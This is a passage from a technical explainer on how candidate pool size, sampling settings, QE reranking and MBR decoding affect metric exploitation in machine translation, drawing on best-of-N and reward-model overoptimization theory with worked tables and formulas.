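# How candidate pool size and sampling choices affect metric exploitation in machine translation

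## Choosing one translation from many with a learned metric

A machine translation system can produce many different translations of the same sentence. Developers often generate a set of candidates, score each one with an automatic quality metric, and output the one with the best score. This is called reranking. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Quit While You're Ahead* that nearly all the top systems in recent translation tasks at WMT, the field's main annual competition, used reranking, either to produce their output or to build training data.

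The candidate pool is the set of candidate translations for one source sentence, and the pool size, N, is the number of candidates in it. Reranking usually improves translations, but metrics make mistakes, so always choosing the top-scoring candidate will sometimes select one whose score is mistakenly high. How often this happens depends on the metric and on what is in the pool.

### Why the most probable translation need not be the best

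A neural translation model builds a translation one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source sentence x and the tokens already in place. The probability of a complete translation y is the product of these step probabilities. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

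$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

For example, a translation of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36 and log-probability −1.02. No token's probability exceeds 1, so the log-probability is never above zero, and adding a token cannot raise it.

Translation systems conventionally try to output the most probable translation. They can't check every possible sentence, so most use beam search, which extends a handful of high-probability partial translations in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. This only makes sense if probable translations are also good ones. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where they are not. For the German sentence *Der Ausbruch sei "mit Ansage" gekommen*, beam search returned the word-for-word translation *The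 outbreak came "with announcement"*, with a log-probability of −2.82. One human translator correctly wrote that the outbreak occurred "predictably" and another that it happened "on cue", but the model gave these translations log-probabilities of −18.1 and −18.74. If these are natural logarithms, the bad translation was more than four million times as probable as either good one.

The literal version uses frequent words in a direct order, so the model gives each word a reasonable probability. An idiomatic version needs at least one rare choice, and because an idiom can usually be phrased in several ways, the model's probability is split among them. Length also affects probability. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas et al., 2022) cites earlier work in which the most probable output was often the empty string.

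The gap also appears in averages. On an English–German news test, the mean log-probability was −11.5 for beam outputs and −38.0 for a set of human translations, yet professional raters gave the human translations a lower error score (0.39 against 2.03). In the German–English direction, the human translations were again much less probable, but raters scored them slightly worse than the beam outputs because they contained some critical errors. Probability and quality are only loosely related, so developers look for another way to choose among translations.

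### What a learned metric is trained on

Older metrics such as BLEU and ChrF count how many words or characters a candidate shares with a human reference translation. They take little compute, but they give low scores to good translations that use different words from the reference. A learned metric is a neural network trained to predict the scores human raters would give.

COMET is a typical learned metric. A pretrained language model turns the source, the candidate and the reference into three vectors, and a small network on top maps them to a score (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024, *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*). Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its score and the human one. BLEURT compares the candidate with the reference only. In *BLEURT*, Sellam and colleagues (2020) trained it first on many synthetic sentence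 pairs and then on human ratings. CometKiwi scores a candidate from the source alone. In *CometKiwi*, Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) pretrained it on 657,000 rated translations from WMT and then adapted it to work without a reference.

Most of the ratings come from past WMT competitions, so they cover the kinds of text and errors that appeared there, and other errors are rare or missing. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects MetricX, Google's learned metric, by pairing translations with damaged versions and counting how often the metric ranked the damaged version lower. Without special training, the metric did so in 81% of pairs when the damaged version was a fluent but unrelated sentence, 69% when part of the translation was missing, and 51%, about chance, when the translation was empty. Adding artificial examples of these failures and more human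 ratings to the training data raised all three figures to 96% or above. Developers can evidently repair the failures they anticipate, but not every metric has been repaired. *Remedy-R* (2025), which proposes a competing metric, reports that xCOMET, a more recent member of the COMET family, gave average scores of 73.8% to empty translations and 82.0% to exact copies of the source.

Unfamiliar subject matter causes a milder version of the same problem. Zouhar and colleagues collected about 25,000 expert judgements of biomedical translations and found that metrics trained on human ratings beat simple overlap metrics by much less there than on WMT text. COMET was still the best metric they tested. Adding 6,000 biomedical judgements to its training raised its correlation with human judgement from 0.287 to 0.328, which suggests that the gap was due to the training data rather than the metric's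 design.

*Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* (Huang, 2023) found that BLEURT and COMET can also score translations too low, tending to penalize slightly damaged ones more than people do. The paper also notes that using a metric to choose outputs inevitably means applying it to text that existing systems rarely produce. A large pool of random samples contains plenty of such text. Freitag and colleagues used a version of BLEURT whose training data included random sentence pairs because very bad translations come up frequently when a metric scores a candidate list.

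### Quality-estimation reranking and MBR decoding

There are two main ways to select from a pool. Quality-estimation (QE) reranking uses a metric q that scores a candidate h from the source sentence x alone, and outputs the candidate in the pool C with the highest score:

$$\hat{y}_{\mathrm{QE}} = \arg\max_{h \in C} \; q(x, h)$$

A pool of N candidates needs N metric evaluations, and no candidate's score depends on what else is in the pool.

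Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric u that compares a candidate with a reference. Ideally one would score each candidate against every translation a human might write, weighted by how likely a human is to write it, and pick the candidate with the best average. Nobody knows that distribution, so MBR decoding substitutes the translation model's own distribution. Since it is impossible to sum over all sentences, a finite set of M model samples, r₁ to r_M, stands in for the references. These samples are called pseudo-references:

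$$\hat{y}_{\mathrm{MBR}} = \arg\max_{h \in C} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} u(h, r_j)$$

This takes N × M evaluations. Usually the same samples serve as both candidates and pseudo-references, so the number of evaluations grows with the square of N. Freitag and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per sentence, which requires a million BLEURT scores for each sentence.

The table below works through both rules for the German sentence above. The candidates and all the scores are invented.

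| Candidate | QE score | Compared with A | Compared with B | Compared with C | MBR average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The outbreak came "with announcement". | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B: The outbreak came as no surprise. | 0.78 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.46 | **0.73** |
| C: The outbreak was announced on Monday. | **0.82** | 0.42 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

QE reranking outputs C, a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning and an invented weekday, because the metric happens to overrate it. MBR decoding outputs B. C has little in common with the other two candidates, which lowers its average.

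This protection depends on the error being unusual. Suppose the model had produced a fourth candidate, nearly a copy of C, that scored 0.95 against C and the same as C against the other candidates. C's average would rise to about 0.71, B's would fall to about 0.67, and MBR decoding, too, would choose the mistranslation.

Freitag and colleagues list three ways in which MBR decoding can go wrong. The model's distribution may be far from that of human translators. The metric may be unreliable when the pseudo-references are poor, since its developers built it for comparison with good human references. The winning candidate may also be a kind of text that the metric scores unreliably, so even a high score against human references would not guarantee a good translation. Only human raters can check for this third problem.

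### How to read the evaluation scores

The most detailed human evaluation in common use is MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in the form set out in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). Professional translators mark every error in a segment, which is usually a sentence, up to a maximum of five. A major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1, while a segment too garbled to analyse gets 25. Scores therefore run from 0 (perfect) to 25. In the paper's English–German data, the best machine system averaged 2.02 and the three human translations averaged between 0.75 and 1.41.

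MQM scoring varies in two ways that can confuse readers. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) explain in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* that recent WMT campaigns have dropped the cap of 25 because their segments are longer. Fernandes and colleagues report MQM on a reversed scale, where higher is better.

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduces ESA, a cheaper alternative to MQM. Raters mark errors as minor or major without classifying them further, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100, where higher is better. They don't need to be MQM specialists. In a test on 13 sets of English–German translations, ESA ranked 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as an independent MQM evaluation. A newer variant, *Contrastive ESA* (2026), adds descriptions to the scores. A score of 85 or more means that a translation needs little or no proofreading, and a score of 45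 to 60 means that it is usable only after substantial revision.

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so most experiments on pool size rely on automatic scores, and these scores do not all agree.

| Metric | What it compares the candidate with | Better scores are |
|---|---|---|
| ChrF++ | Reference (overlap of characters and words) | Higher |
| BLEURT | Reference | Higher |
| COMET | Source and reference | Higher |
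| CometKiwi | Source | Higher |
| xCOMET | Source, with or without a reference | Higher |
| MetricX | Source, reference or both | Lower (it predicts an MQM error score) |
| GEMBA | Source (a large language model lists the errors) | Higher (scores are negative, so nearer to zero) |

Chen and colleagues applied MBR decoding to the output of Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model, on the WMT24 test set. The selected translations scored 42.09 on ChrF++, 0.752 on xCOMET, 5.17 on MetricX and −7.82 on GEMBA.

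### Metric exploitation

A score from the selection metric, the metric used to choose the output, is weak evidence that the output is good, because the procedure chose the output for that score. Researchers therefore also report independent metrics, which were not used in the selection. But independence is a matter of degree, because most learned metrics share training data and may miss the same errors. Chen and colleagues selected translations with COMET and CometKiwi, and included GEMBA among their evaluation metrics because it works differently from the COMET family.

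A metric can miss a loss of quality when it is closely related to the metric used to select the translations. Fernandes and colleagues used QE reranking with COMET-QE, a reference-free metric related to COMET, to select English–Russian translations from pools of 200 candidates. Compared with beam search, this raised the COMET score from 0.536 to 0.621, but human ratings on a five-point scale fell from 3.62 to 3.25, and critical errors rose from 49 to 80 in a separate MQM evaluation.

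*Metric exploitation* is the selection of outputs that score highly because of the metric's errors rather than their quality. It requires only a pool that contains an overrated candidate and a rule that picks the highest score. The term does not imply intent by the translation model, which may never have been exposed to the metric.

The contents of the pool therefore matter a great deal. Freitag and colleagues also tried QE reranking on their 1,000 random samples per sentence. With the newer of two COMET-QE versions, professional translators rated the selected outputs at 3.44 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 4.47 for beam search and 4.67 for MBR decoding with BLEURT. Some of the selected outputs had nothing to do with the source sentence. The researchers suspected that this happened because random sampling had put unrelated sentences into the pool and QE reranking does not compare candidates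 with one another.

Beam search would seldom have put such sentences in the pool, but it would also have left out many good translations to which the model assigns low probability. A developer can set the size of the pool, for example to eight candidates or a thousand, and the width of a beam search. When sampling, the developer can draw on the model's full distribution or cut off improbable tokens, and can raise or lower the temperature, which makes improbable tokens more or less likely. These settings determine how many candidates the metric can choose from and which errors can be among them.

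## Why the top score in a larger pool overstates quality

A larger pool contains more good translations, but it is also more likely to contain one that the metric greatly overrates. As the pool grows, the top score therefore tends to rise faster than the quality of the translation that receives it.

### The expected top score

Suppose that the N candidates for a sentence are independent samples and that their metric scores follow a normal distribution. It is convenient to measure each score in standard deviations from the average candidate, which then scores 0. The top score is below x only if all N scores are below x. This has probability Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the probability that one standard normal draw falls below x. With φ for the normal density, the expected top score is

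$$m_N = N \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{N-1} \, dx$$

This is the r = 1 case of a general formula that *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives for the r-th largest of N draws. A computer can evaluate the integral numerically, and Chen and Tyler (1999) showed that Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/N)) is a close approximation. The expected top score grows very slowly, from about 1.42 for 8 candidates to 2.34 for 64 and 3.25 for 1,024. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites the classical result that m_N never exceeds √(2 log N) and approaches it for very large N.

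Let ρ be the correlation between metric score and true quality among the candidates for one sentence. If the two are jointly normal, a candidate with score s has an expected quality of ρs, also in standard deviations. The top-scoring candidate's expected quality is therefore ρ × m_N. The table uses ρ = 0.4, an illustrative value.

| Pool size | Expected top score | Expected quality of the winner | Gap |
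|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.94 | 1.41 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 1.30 | 1.95 |

The gap between the top score and actual quality more than doubles between 8 and 1,024 candidates, but quality never falls. Under these assumptions, a larger pool is always worth having, even with a poor metric, if we ignore the computation required. The top score is just not a reliable estimate of quality.

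The overstatement is larger when score and quality share a scale. Suppose that the score equals the true quality plus an independent normal error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that each extra point of score then brings this many points of quality, on average:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

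A gain in the metric corresponds to a gain in quality ρ² times as large, so when ρ = 0.4, a one-point metric gain corresponds to a 0.16-point quality gain.

In principle, a developer could correct this overstatement by shrinking all scores towards the average. If each score equalled the average quality of candidates with the same features, the top score would also be right on average. Training a metric to minimize squared error moves its scores closer to that average quality, but only for text like its training data. Shrinking every score by the same factor would make the reported score more accurate, but the same translation would win because the ranking would not change.

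### When quality falls

The result that quality never falls depends on the normal distribution, and specifically on its upper tail. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *Whether or Where?*, a study of best-of-N, the general name for drawing N outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. Let u be a candidate's percentile among all the outputs that the model might sample for this input, ranked by score and written as a number from 0 to 1. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at that percentile. The expected quality of the winner is

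$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u) \, N u^{N-1} \, du$$

The factor N u^(N−1) is the probability density of the winner's percentile, and it concentrates near 1 as N grows. The winner comes from the top 1% of the model's outputs about 8% of the time with 8 candidates, 47% of the time with 64, and almost always with 1,024. A correlation computed over all candidates mostly reflects the other 99% of outputs. Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can fall only if Q(u) falls somewhere, meaning that some higher-scoring outputs are worse on average than some lower-scoring ones.

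Whether this happens at the top depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If a bad translation has a quality of 0 and a good one has a quality of 1, a candidate that scores 10 could be a good translation with an error of 9 or a bad one with an error of 10. The table compares the two cases for three error distributions, each with a scale of 1.

| Distribution of metric errors | An error of 4 is more likely than 5 by a factor of | An error of 9 is more likely than 10 by a factor of | Quality of the winner as N grows |
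|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90 | 13,000 | Rises towards the best possible |
| Laplace | 2.7 | 2.7 | Rises to a plateau |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.2 | 1.5 | Returns to that of a random sample |

With normal errors, a very high score is overwhelming evidence that the translation is good, because a bad translation would need a far rarer error to reach the same score. With errors from a Student's t distribution, whose heavy tails make extreme values fairly common, the factor approaches 1 and an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. The last column gives the limits that Gui and colleagues derive when quality is bounded and errors are independent of it.

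The simulations went up to 512 candidates. Quality kept rising with pool size when the errors were normally distributed, but it peaked and then declined when they followed a t-distribution with up to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually decline. Quality can therefore rise across every pool size tested and still decline in larger pools.

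Normally distributed metric errors can also make the quality of the selected translation fall as the pool grows, if the errors are larger for bad translations. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. Suppose that half of the sampled translations are good, with scores averaging 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the bad half average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A good translation is more likely than a bad one to score above 1 (50% against 31%), and the two are equally likely to score above 2. Above 4, bad translations outnumber good ones by about 17 to 1, and the top score in a large enough pool will nearly always be above 4.

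Gui and colleagues found in simulations of this kind that the quality of the selected output could fall below that of a random sample. In one of the failing settings, the metric still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, so good accuracy on ordinary comparisons does not rule out this problem. The problem is plausible in translation because learned metrics are least reliable on strange outputs.

Evidence on how often real metrics fail like this is mixed, and comes from language models rather than translation. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, a network trained to score a language model's answers much as a learned metric scores translations. Failures in the tail were rare and all occurred in code generation, but the pools held only 32 responses per prompt. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the same problem in reinforcement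 learning, where training rather than selection raises the score. The reward models they measured had errors consistent with light tails, though they warn that the errors of future models may not be light-tailed.

### Rare errors and the product of N and p

A simpler way for quality to fall is for the model to produce, very occasionally, a type of bad output that the metric scores above everything else. A fluent sentence unrelated to the source could be one. If each sample has probability p of being such an output, the pool contains at least one with probability

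$$1 - (1-p)^N \approx 1 - e^{-Np}$$

Whenever the pool contains a bad output that the metric scores above good translations, reranking selects a bad output. If each candidate has a probability p = 0.1% of being such an output, this happens for 0.8% of sentences with 8 candidates, 6% with 64 and 64% with 1,024. A developer who inspected a thousand random samples would expect to find one bad output, but reranking pools of about that size would make most of the final translations bad.

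For small p, the probability depends almost entirely on the product Np, so halving p has about the same effect as halving N. When Np is well below 1, the probability is roughly Np, and doubling the pool roughly doubles the risk. If a better sampling rule made these outputs 16 times rarer, a pool of 1,024 would have the same 6% risk as a pool of 64 does now.

Cutting p is usually the better option if it costs nothing else, because a smaller pool also gives up good candidates. To see this, take the normal model with ρ = 0.4 and add a class of bad outputs that always win and are 3 standard deviations worse than the average candidate. The winner's expected quality is then:

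| Pool size | No such outputs | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| 1,024 | 1.30 | 0.88 | −1.46 |

With p = 0.1%, quality peaks at about 0.71 with roughly 40 candidates, and with 1,024 it is far below the quality of a single random sample. Reducing p to 0.01% moves the peak to around 300 candidates and raises it to 1.03. The calculation assumes that the change in sampling does not affect the other candidates. A stricter sampling rule may also remove good translations that have low probability under the model, which would reduce the benefit.

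Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If two metrics differ only in their top-scoring fraction δ of outputs, the expected quality of their winners from a pool of N candidates differs by at most Nδ times the range of possible quality. A defect confined to the top 0.1% therefore has little effect in pools of 10 or 20 but can dominate in pools of several thousand. For this reason, they advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the largest pool tested.

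Freitag and colleagues saw QE reranking select unrelated sentences, which looks much like this case. They did not measure how often such sentences occurred in the pool, so their experiment gives no estimate of p.

### How far selection moves the output

Pool size is an awkward measure of how strongly a procedure selects, because going from 1 candidate to 8 matters much more than going from 1,001 to 1,008. Language model researchers often instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of selected outputs and the model's original distribution. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability after selection to its probability before, averaged over the selected outputs. It is 0 when selection leaves the distribution unchanged.

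For best-of-N the percentile u gives the answer directly. A single sample is equally likely to fall at any percentile, so its density is 1, while the winner's density is N u^(N−1). The divergence between the two is

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

| Pool size | Divergence by the formula | Square root of the divergence | Highest possible win rate on the metric |
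|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 88.9% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 98.5% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 99.9% |

The last column, N/(N+1), is how often the winner can outscore a fresh sample from the same model, counting ties as half. Each of the N + 1 independent samples is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one scores highest only once in N + 1 times. This win rate is the same for an excellent metric and a useless one, so a 98% win rate for reranked output on the selection metric provides almost no information about translation quality.

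*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the divergence formula, which many papers used as if it were exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation treats percentiles as continuous, but a model produces discrete outputs, some of which are likely enough to be drawn more than once. The paper's simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. However many samples one draws, selection can at most output the better one every time. This doubles its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as the number of samples increases.

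The formula is accurate if repeats are unlikely. Beirami and colleagues show that when no single output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N−1)δ. For 64 candidates, this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 only if every possible translation has a probability below about 1 in 80,000. On short sentences, translation models often assign higher probabilities than this. The literal beam output *The outbreak came "with announcement"* had a log-probability of −2.82, or a probability of about 6%, so a pool of 64 samples would contain nearly four copies of it on average. If the metric also scored it highest, choosing the top-scoring output from a pool of 1,024 would select it almost every time. The true divergence would then be 2.82, less than half the formula's value.

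For long sentences with many acceptable wordings, repeats are rarer and the formula is more accurate. Because the formula can only overestimate the distance from the original model, plotting quality against it makes best-of-N appear to move further from that model than it did.

### The 2022 experiments with a "gold" reward model

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure systematically how quality changes as selection becomes stronger. Collecting human ratings for tens of thousands of outputs per prompt would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model marked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions. The researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and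 kept the rest for testing. They then drew many responses from a language model, picked the one that a proxy scored highest, and checked its gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the divergence, and the average gold score of an unselected response set to 0, the following curve fitted the results:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. When d is small, the βd term is also small, and the gold score rises almost in proportion to d. The derivative, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). (One figure caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.) At d = α/β, the gold score is back to its starting value.

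The team chose this form using pools of up to 1,000 responses and then tested it on pools of up to 60,000, where it predicted the results well. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their gold scores declined less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Because d grows so slowly with N, the peak is broad. If the peak for some metric were at 64 candidates, then under the fitted curve a pool of 8 would achieve 85% of the maximum gain and a pool of 1,024 would achieve 87%. The gain would not reach zero until about 890,000 candidates. In the rare-error example above, quality declined much more sharply, collapsing between 64 and 1,024 candidates. A smooth average curve from one setting is therefore a poor guide to how badly a different metric might fail.

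Gao and colleagues attribute the α term partly to ordinary noise, as in the normal model. Since normal noise alone can't make quality fall, they attribute most of the β term to responses unlike the proxy's training data. When they compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

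In the paper's example, the question is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 responses, the proxy's top-scoring response was "A sponge". With 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 versus 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 versus 0.48). With 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which the gold model rated above the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from another reward model, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the difference between the gold model and what people actually want.

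The fitted curve is also specific to best-of-N. For reinforcement learning, the team needed a different form, d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this form fitted methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well. The curves are useful summaries of particular experiments, but no derivation shows that their constants apply to a translation metric.

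### Coverage and the 2025 theory of best-of-N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked what can be guaranteed without assuming any particular error distribution. They compare best-of-N with an ideal way of producing outputs, called the comparator, and bound the regret, meaning how much worse the selected output is on average. Two quantities determine the bound. One is ε², the reward model's average squared error on ordinary samples from the language model. The other is coverage, which describes how readily the language model produces the outputs that the comparator would choose. Writing π for the language model and π* for the comparator, the coverage coefficient is

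$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

A high coefficient C means poor coverage. If the comparator always outputs one translation, and the model gives that translation a probability of 1%, C is 100. Freitag and colleagues' model gave the idiomatic translation with "predictably" a log-probability of −18.1, so C would be about 70 million if the comparator always output that one. The comparator may instead spread its choices over many good translations. If it samples from the model and keeps only the good ones, which make up a tenth of all samples, C is 10.

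Let R be the largest possible reward. Once N is somewhat larger than C, the main theorem gives

$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{R \, C \log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

where the symbol ≲ hides a constant factor. The first term falls as the pool grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain something as good as the comparator's choice. The second term rises. Selection can make any given output at most N times as probable as it was, since the output has to be among the N samples to win. The average squared error on selected outputs can therefore be up to N times the average on ordinary samples.

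If a metric is exactly right except on a fraction p of outputs, where it is wrong by the full range R, then ε² = pR² and the second term becomes R√(Np). The product Np also appears in the rare-error calculation, but the bound is looser than that direct calculation because it must hold for every pattern of errors with the same mean squared error.

The best pool size balances the two terms and is proportional to (R C log(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3). Ignoring the logarithm, making the metric's typical error eight times smaller justifies a pool four times as large. The formula can't give an actual pool size because its constants are unknown. Huang and colleagues also show that the regret of best-of-N grows like √(Nε²) on some problems. They do not claim that this happens on every problem, and it does not happen in the normal model.

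Even with the best N, the guarantee for best-of-N shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while that of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to ε. This is because raising N helps find better outputs but also gives the metric's errors more influence. Best-of-N does nearly as well as any method under a stricter condition, which limits the ratio of the comparator's probability to the model's for every output, not just on average.

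Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, draws N outputs and uses their scores to compute a threshold λ. It then accepts an output at random, with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ, and never accepts one that scores below λ. A second setting, β (unrelated to the constant in the 2022 curve), controls how selective the procedure is, and selection can make an output at most about R/β times as probable, however large N becomes. Extra samples therefore improve the estimate of λ without making the metric's rarest errors ever more likely to be selected. For any fixed β, the guarantee does not get worse as N grows.

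The experiments give the remedy moderate support. With Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and pools of 8,192 answers to school mathematics problems, best-of-N with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to an unselected answer. InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the largest of the four reward models, best-of-N improved accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%, so even a pool of thousands was worthwhile when the reward model was good. Many differences across tasks were not statistically significant, and the comparison used the best β for InferenceTimePessimism but a fixed N for best-of-N.

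Huang and colleagues suspect that tasks with only right and wrong answers favour best-of-N, because the two versions of coverage are then the same. Translation quality comes in degrees, so their method might have a larger advantage in translation, but they did not test this. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines another alternative, soft best-of-N, which also chooses from the pool at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen.

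### Where translation pools depart from the assumptions

In the normal model, ρ describes candidates for the same sentence. Published correlations between metrics and human ratings are often computed across different sentences, and they can be high partly because a metric gives lower scores to sentences that are hard to translate. This doesn't help choose among candidates for one sentence, so the relevant ρ may be lower than the published figure. The sampling rule may also change ρ, since telling a good translation from nonsense is easier than ranking ten good ones.

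Translation quality is not normally distributed, because no translation can have fewer than zero errors. For an easy sentence, most of the pool may already be close to that limit. As the pool grows, the quality of the top-scoring translation then levels off however well the metric ranks the candidates, but its score can keep rising because of the metric's scoring errors.

The rare-error calculation uses the same p for every sentence, but some source sentences are probably much more likely than others to trigger bad outputs. Suppose that p is 10% for one sentence in a hundred and zero for the rest, which gives the same average of 0.1%. The share of sentences whose pool contains a bad output is then 0.6% with 8 candidates and 1% with either 64 or 1,024. If p were equal for every sentence, the share would be 64% with 1,024 candidates. To predict the damage from a larger pool, a developer therefore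 needs to know how bad samples are spread across sentences as well as their average rate.

The relevant error in Huang and colleagues' theory is the metric's average error on samples from the translation model in use. Tests on WMT submissions do not measure this. Changing the temperature or cutting off improbable tokens changes both this error and the coverage.

All these results also assume that the candidates are independent draws from one distribution. Beam search violates this assumption because its hypotheses often differ by only a word or two, so 64 near-copies offer much less choice than 64 independent samples. Pools that combine several translation systems also violate it, because p and ρ may differ between systems.

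Finally, the derivations require each candidate to have a fixed score. This holds for QE reranking but usually not for MBR decoding, where every added sample also serves as a pseudo-reference and changes the other candidates' scores. In that case, the chance that the pool contains a bad output no longer equals the chance that it is selected.

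## What pool size changes in MBR decoding and in quality-estimation reranking

In QE reranking, a larger pool only adds candidates to choose from. In MBR decoding, it usually also adds pseudo-references, because the same samples serve as both. Extra candidates and extra pseudo-references affect metric exploitation differently, and a developer can set the two numbers separately.

### What extra pseudo-references can correct

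A candidate's score varies from one pseudo-reference to the next. If the pseudo-references are independent samples and these scores have standard deviation σ, the average score over M pseudo-references has a standard error of σ/√M, so halving the error takes four times as many pseudo-references. With σ = 0.10, the standard error is 0.045 for 5 pseudo-references, 0.010 for 100 and 0.003 for 1,000.

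Averaging does nothing about an error that the metric makes against every pseudo-reference. If a metric overrates a candidate by 0.05 whatever it is compared with, the average is 0.05 too high with 5 pseudo-references and with 5,000. A candidate's MBR score therefore has three parts:

$$\text{score}(h) = q(h) + b(h) + e_M(h), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(e_M) = \frac{\sigma^2}{M}$$

Here q is the candidate's true quality, b is the systematic error and e is the sampling noise. The systematic error includes the metric's mistakes and any difference between the model's samples and what human translators would write.

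The table shows how the numbers of candidates and pseudo-references together affect the expected quality of the winner, in standard deviations above the average candidate. It assumes that all three parts are normal and independent, with invented values of 1 for the variances of q and b and 10 for σ².

| Candidates | 5 pseudo-references | 100 pseudo-references | 1,000 pseudo-references |
|---|---|---|---|
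| 8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

Going from 5 to 100 pseudo-references helps a good deal, but going from 100 to 1,000 hardly matters because nearly all the remaining error is systematic. Extra candidates keep helping, but only because the errors in this example are normally distributed. With heavier-tailed systematic errors, extra candidates could lower quality, as they can in best-of-N. In practice, the metric compares every candidate with the same pseudo-references, so some of the noise is common to all candidates and cancels out, and fewer pseudo-references may be enough.

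Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, prove a related result. They bound the regret, which here means how far the selected output falls short of the best possible average score against human translations. With n pseudo-references, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{regret} \le 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{36}{n}\sqrt{d \log d} + 2W$$

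The metric represents each sentence as a d-dimensional vector. W is the Wasserstein distance between the human and model distributions, roughly the least rearrangement that would turn one into the other. The first two terms shrink as n grows, but W does not. In a simplified setting, the paper also considers a metric that differs from the true measure of quality. This difference adds another term that n does not reduce.

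The proof applies only when the metric is an inner product of two sentence vectors, which rules out COMET and MetricX. Its bound indicates the rate of improvement but not the size, because with 1,024 dimensions and 1,000 samples the second term alone is about 3, although the regret cannot exceed 1. The proof also assumes that the ideal translation is among the candidates, so it covers mistakes in judging candidates but not the risk of never sampling a good one.

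### When comparison with other samples protects against errors

An unusual bad translation tends to lose in MBR decoding because most pseudo-references disagree with it. How common does an error have to be before it wins? Suppose that good translations score 0.75 against each other, since their wording varies. Bad translations with the same error are near-copies and score 1.00 against each other, and a good and a bad translation score 0.45. If a share f of the pseudo-references contains the error, the averages are:

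$$\text{bad: } f + 0.45(1-f) \qquad \text{good: } 0.45f + 0.75(1-f)$$

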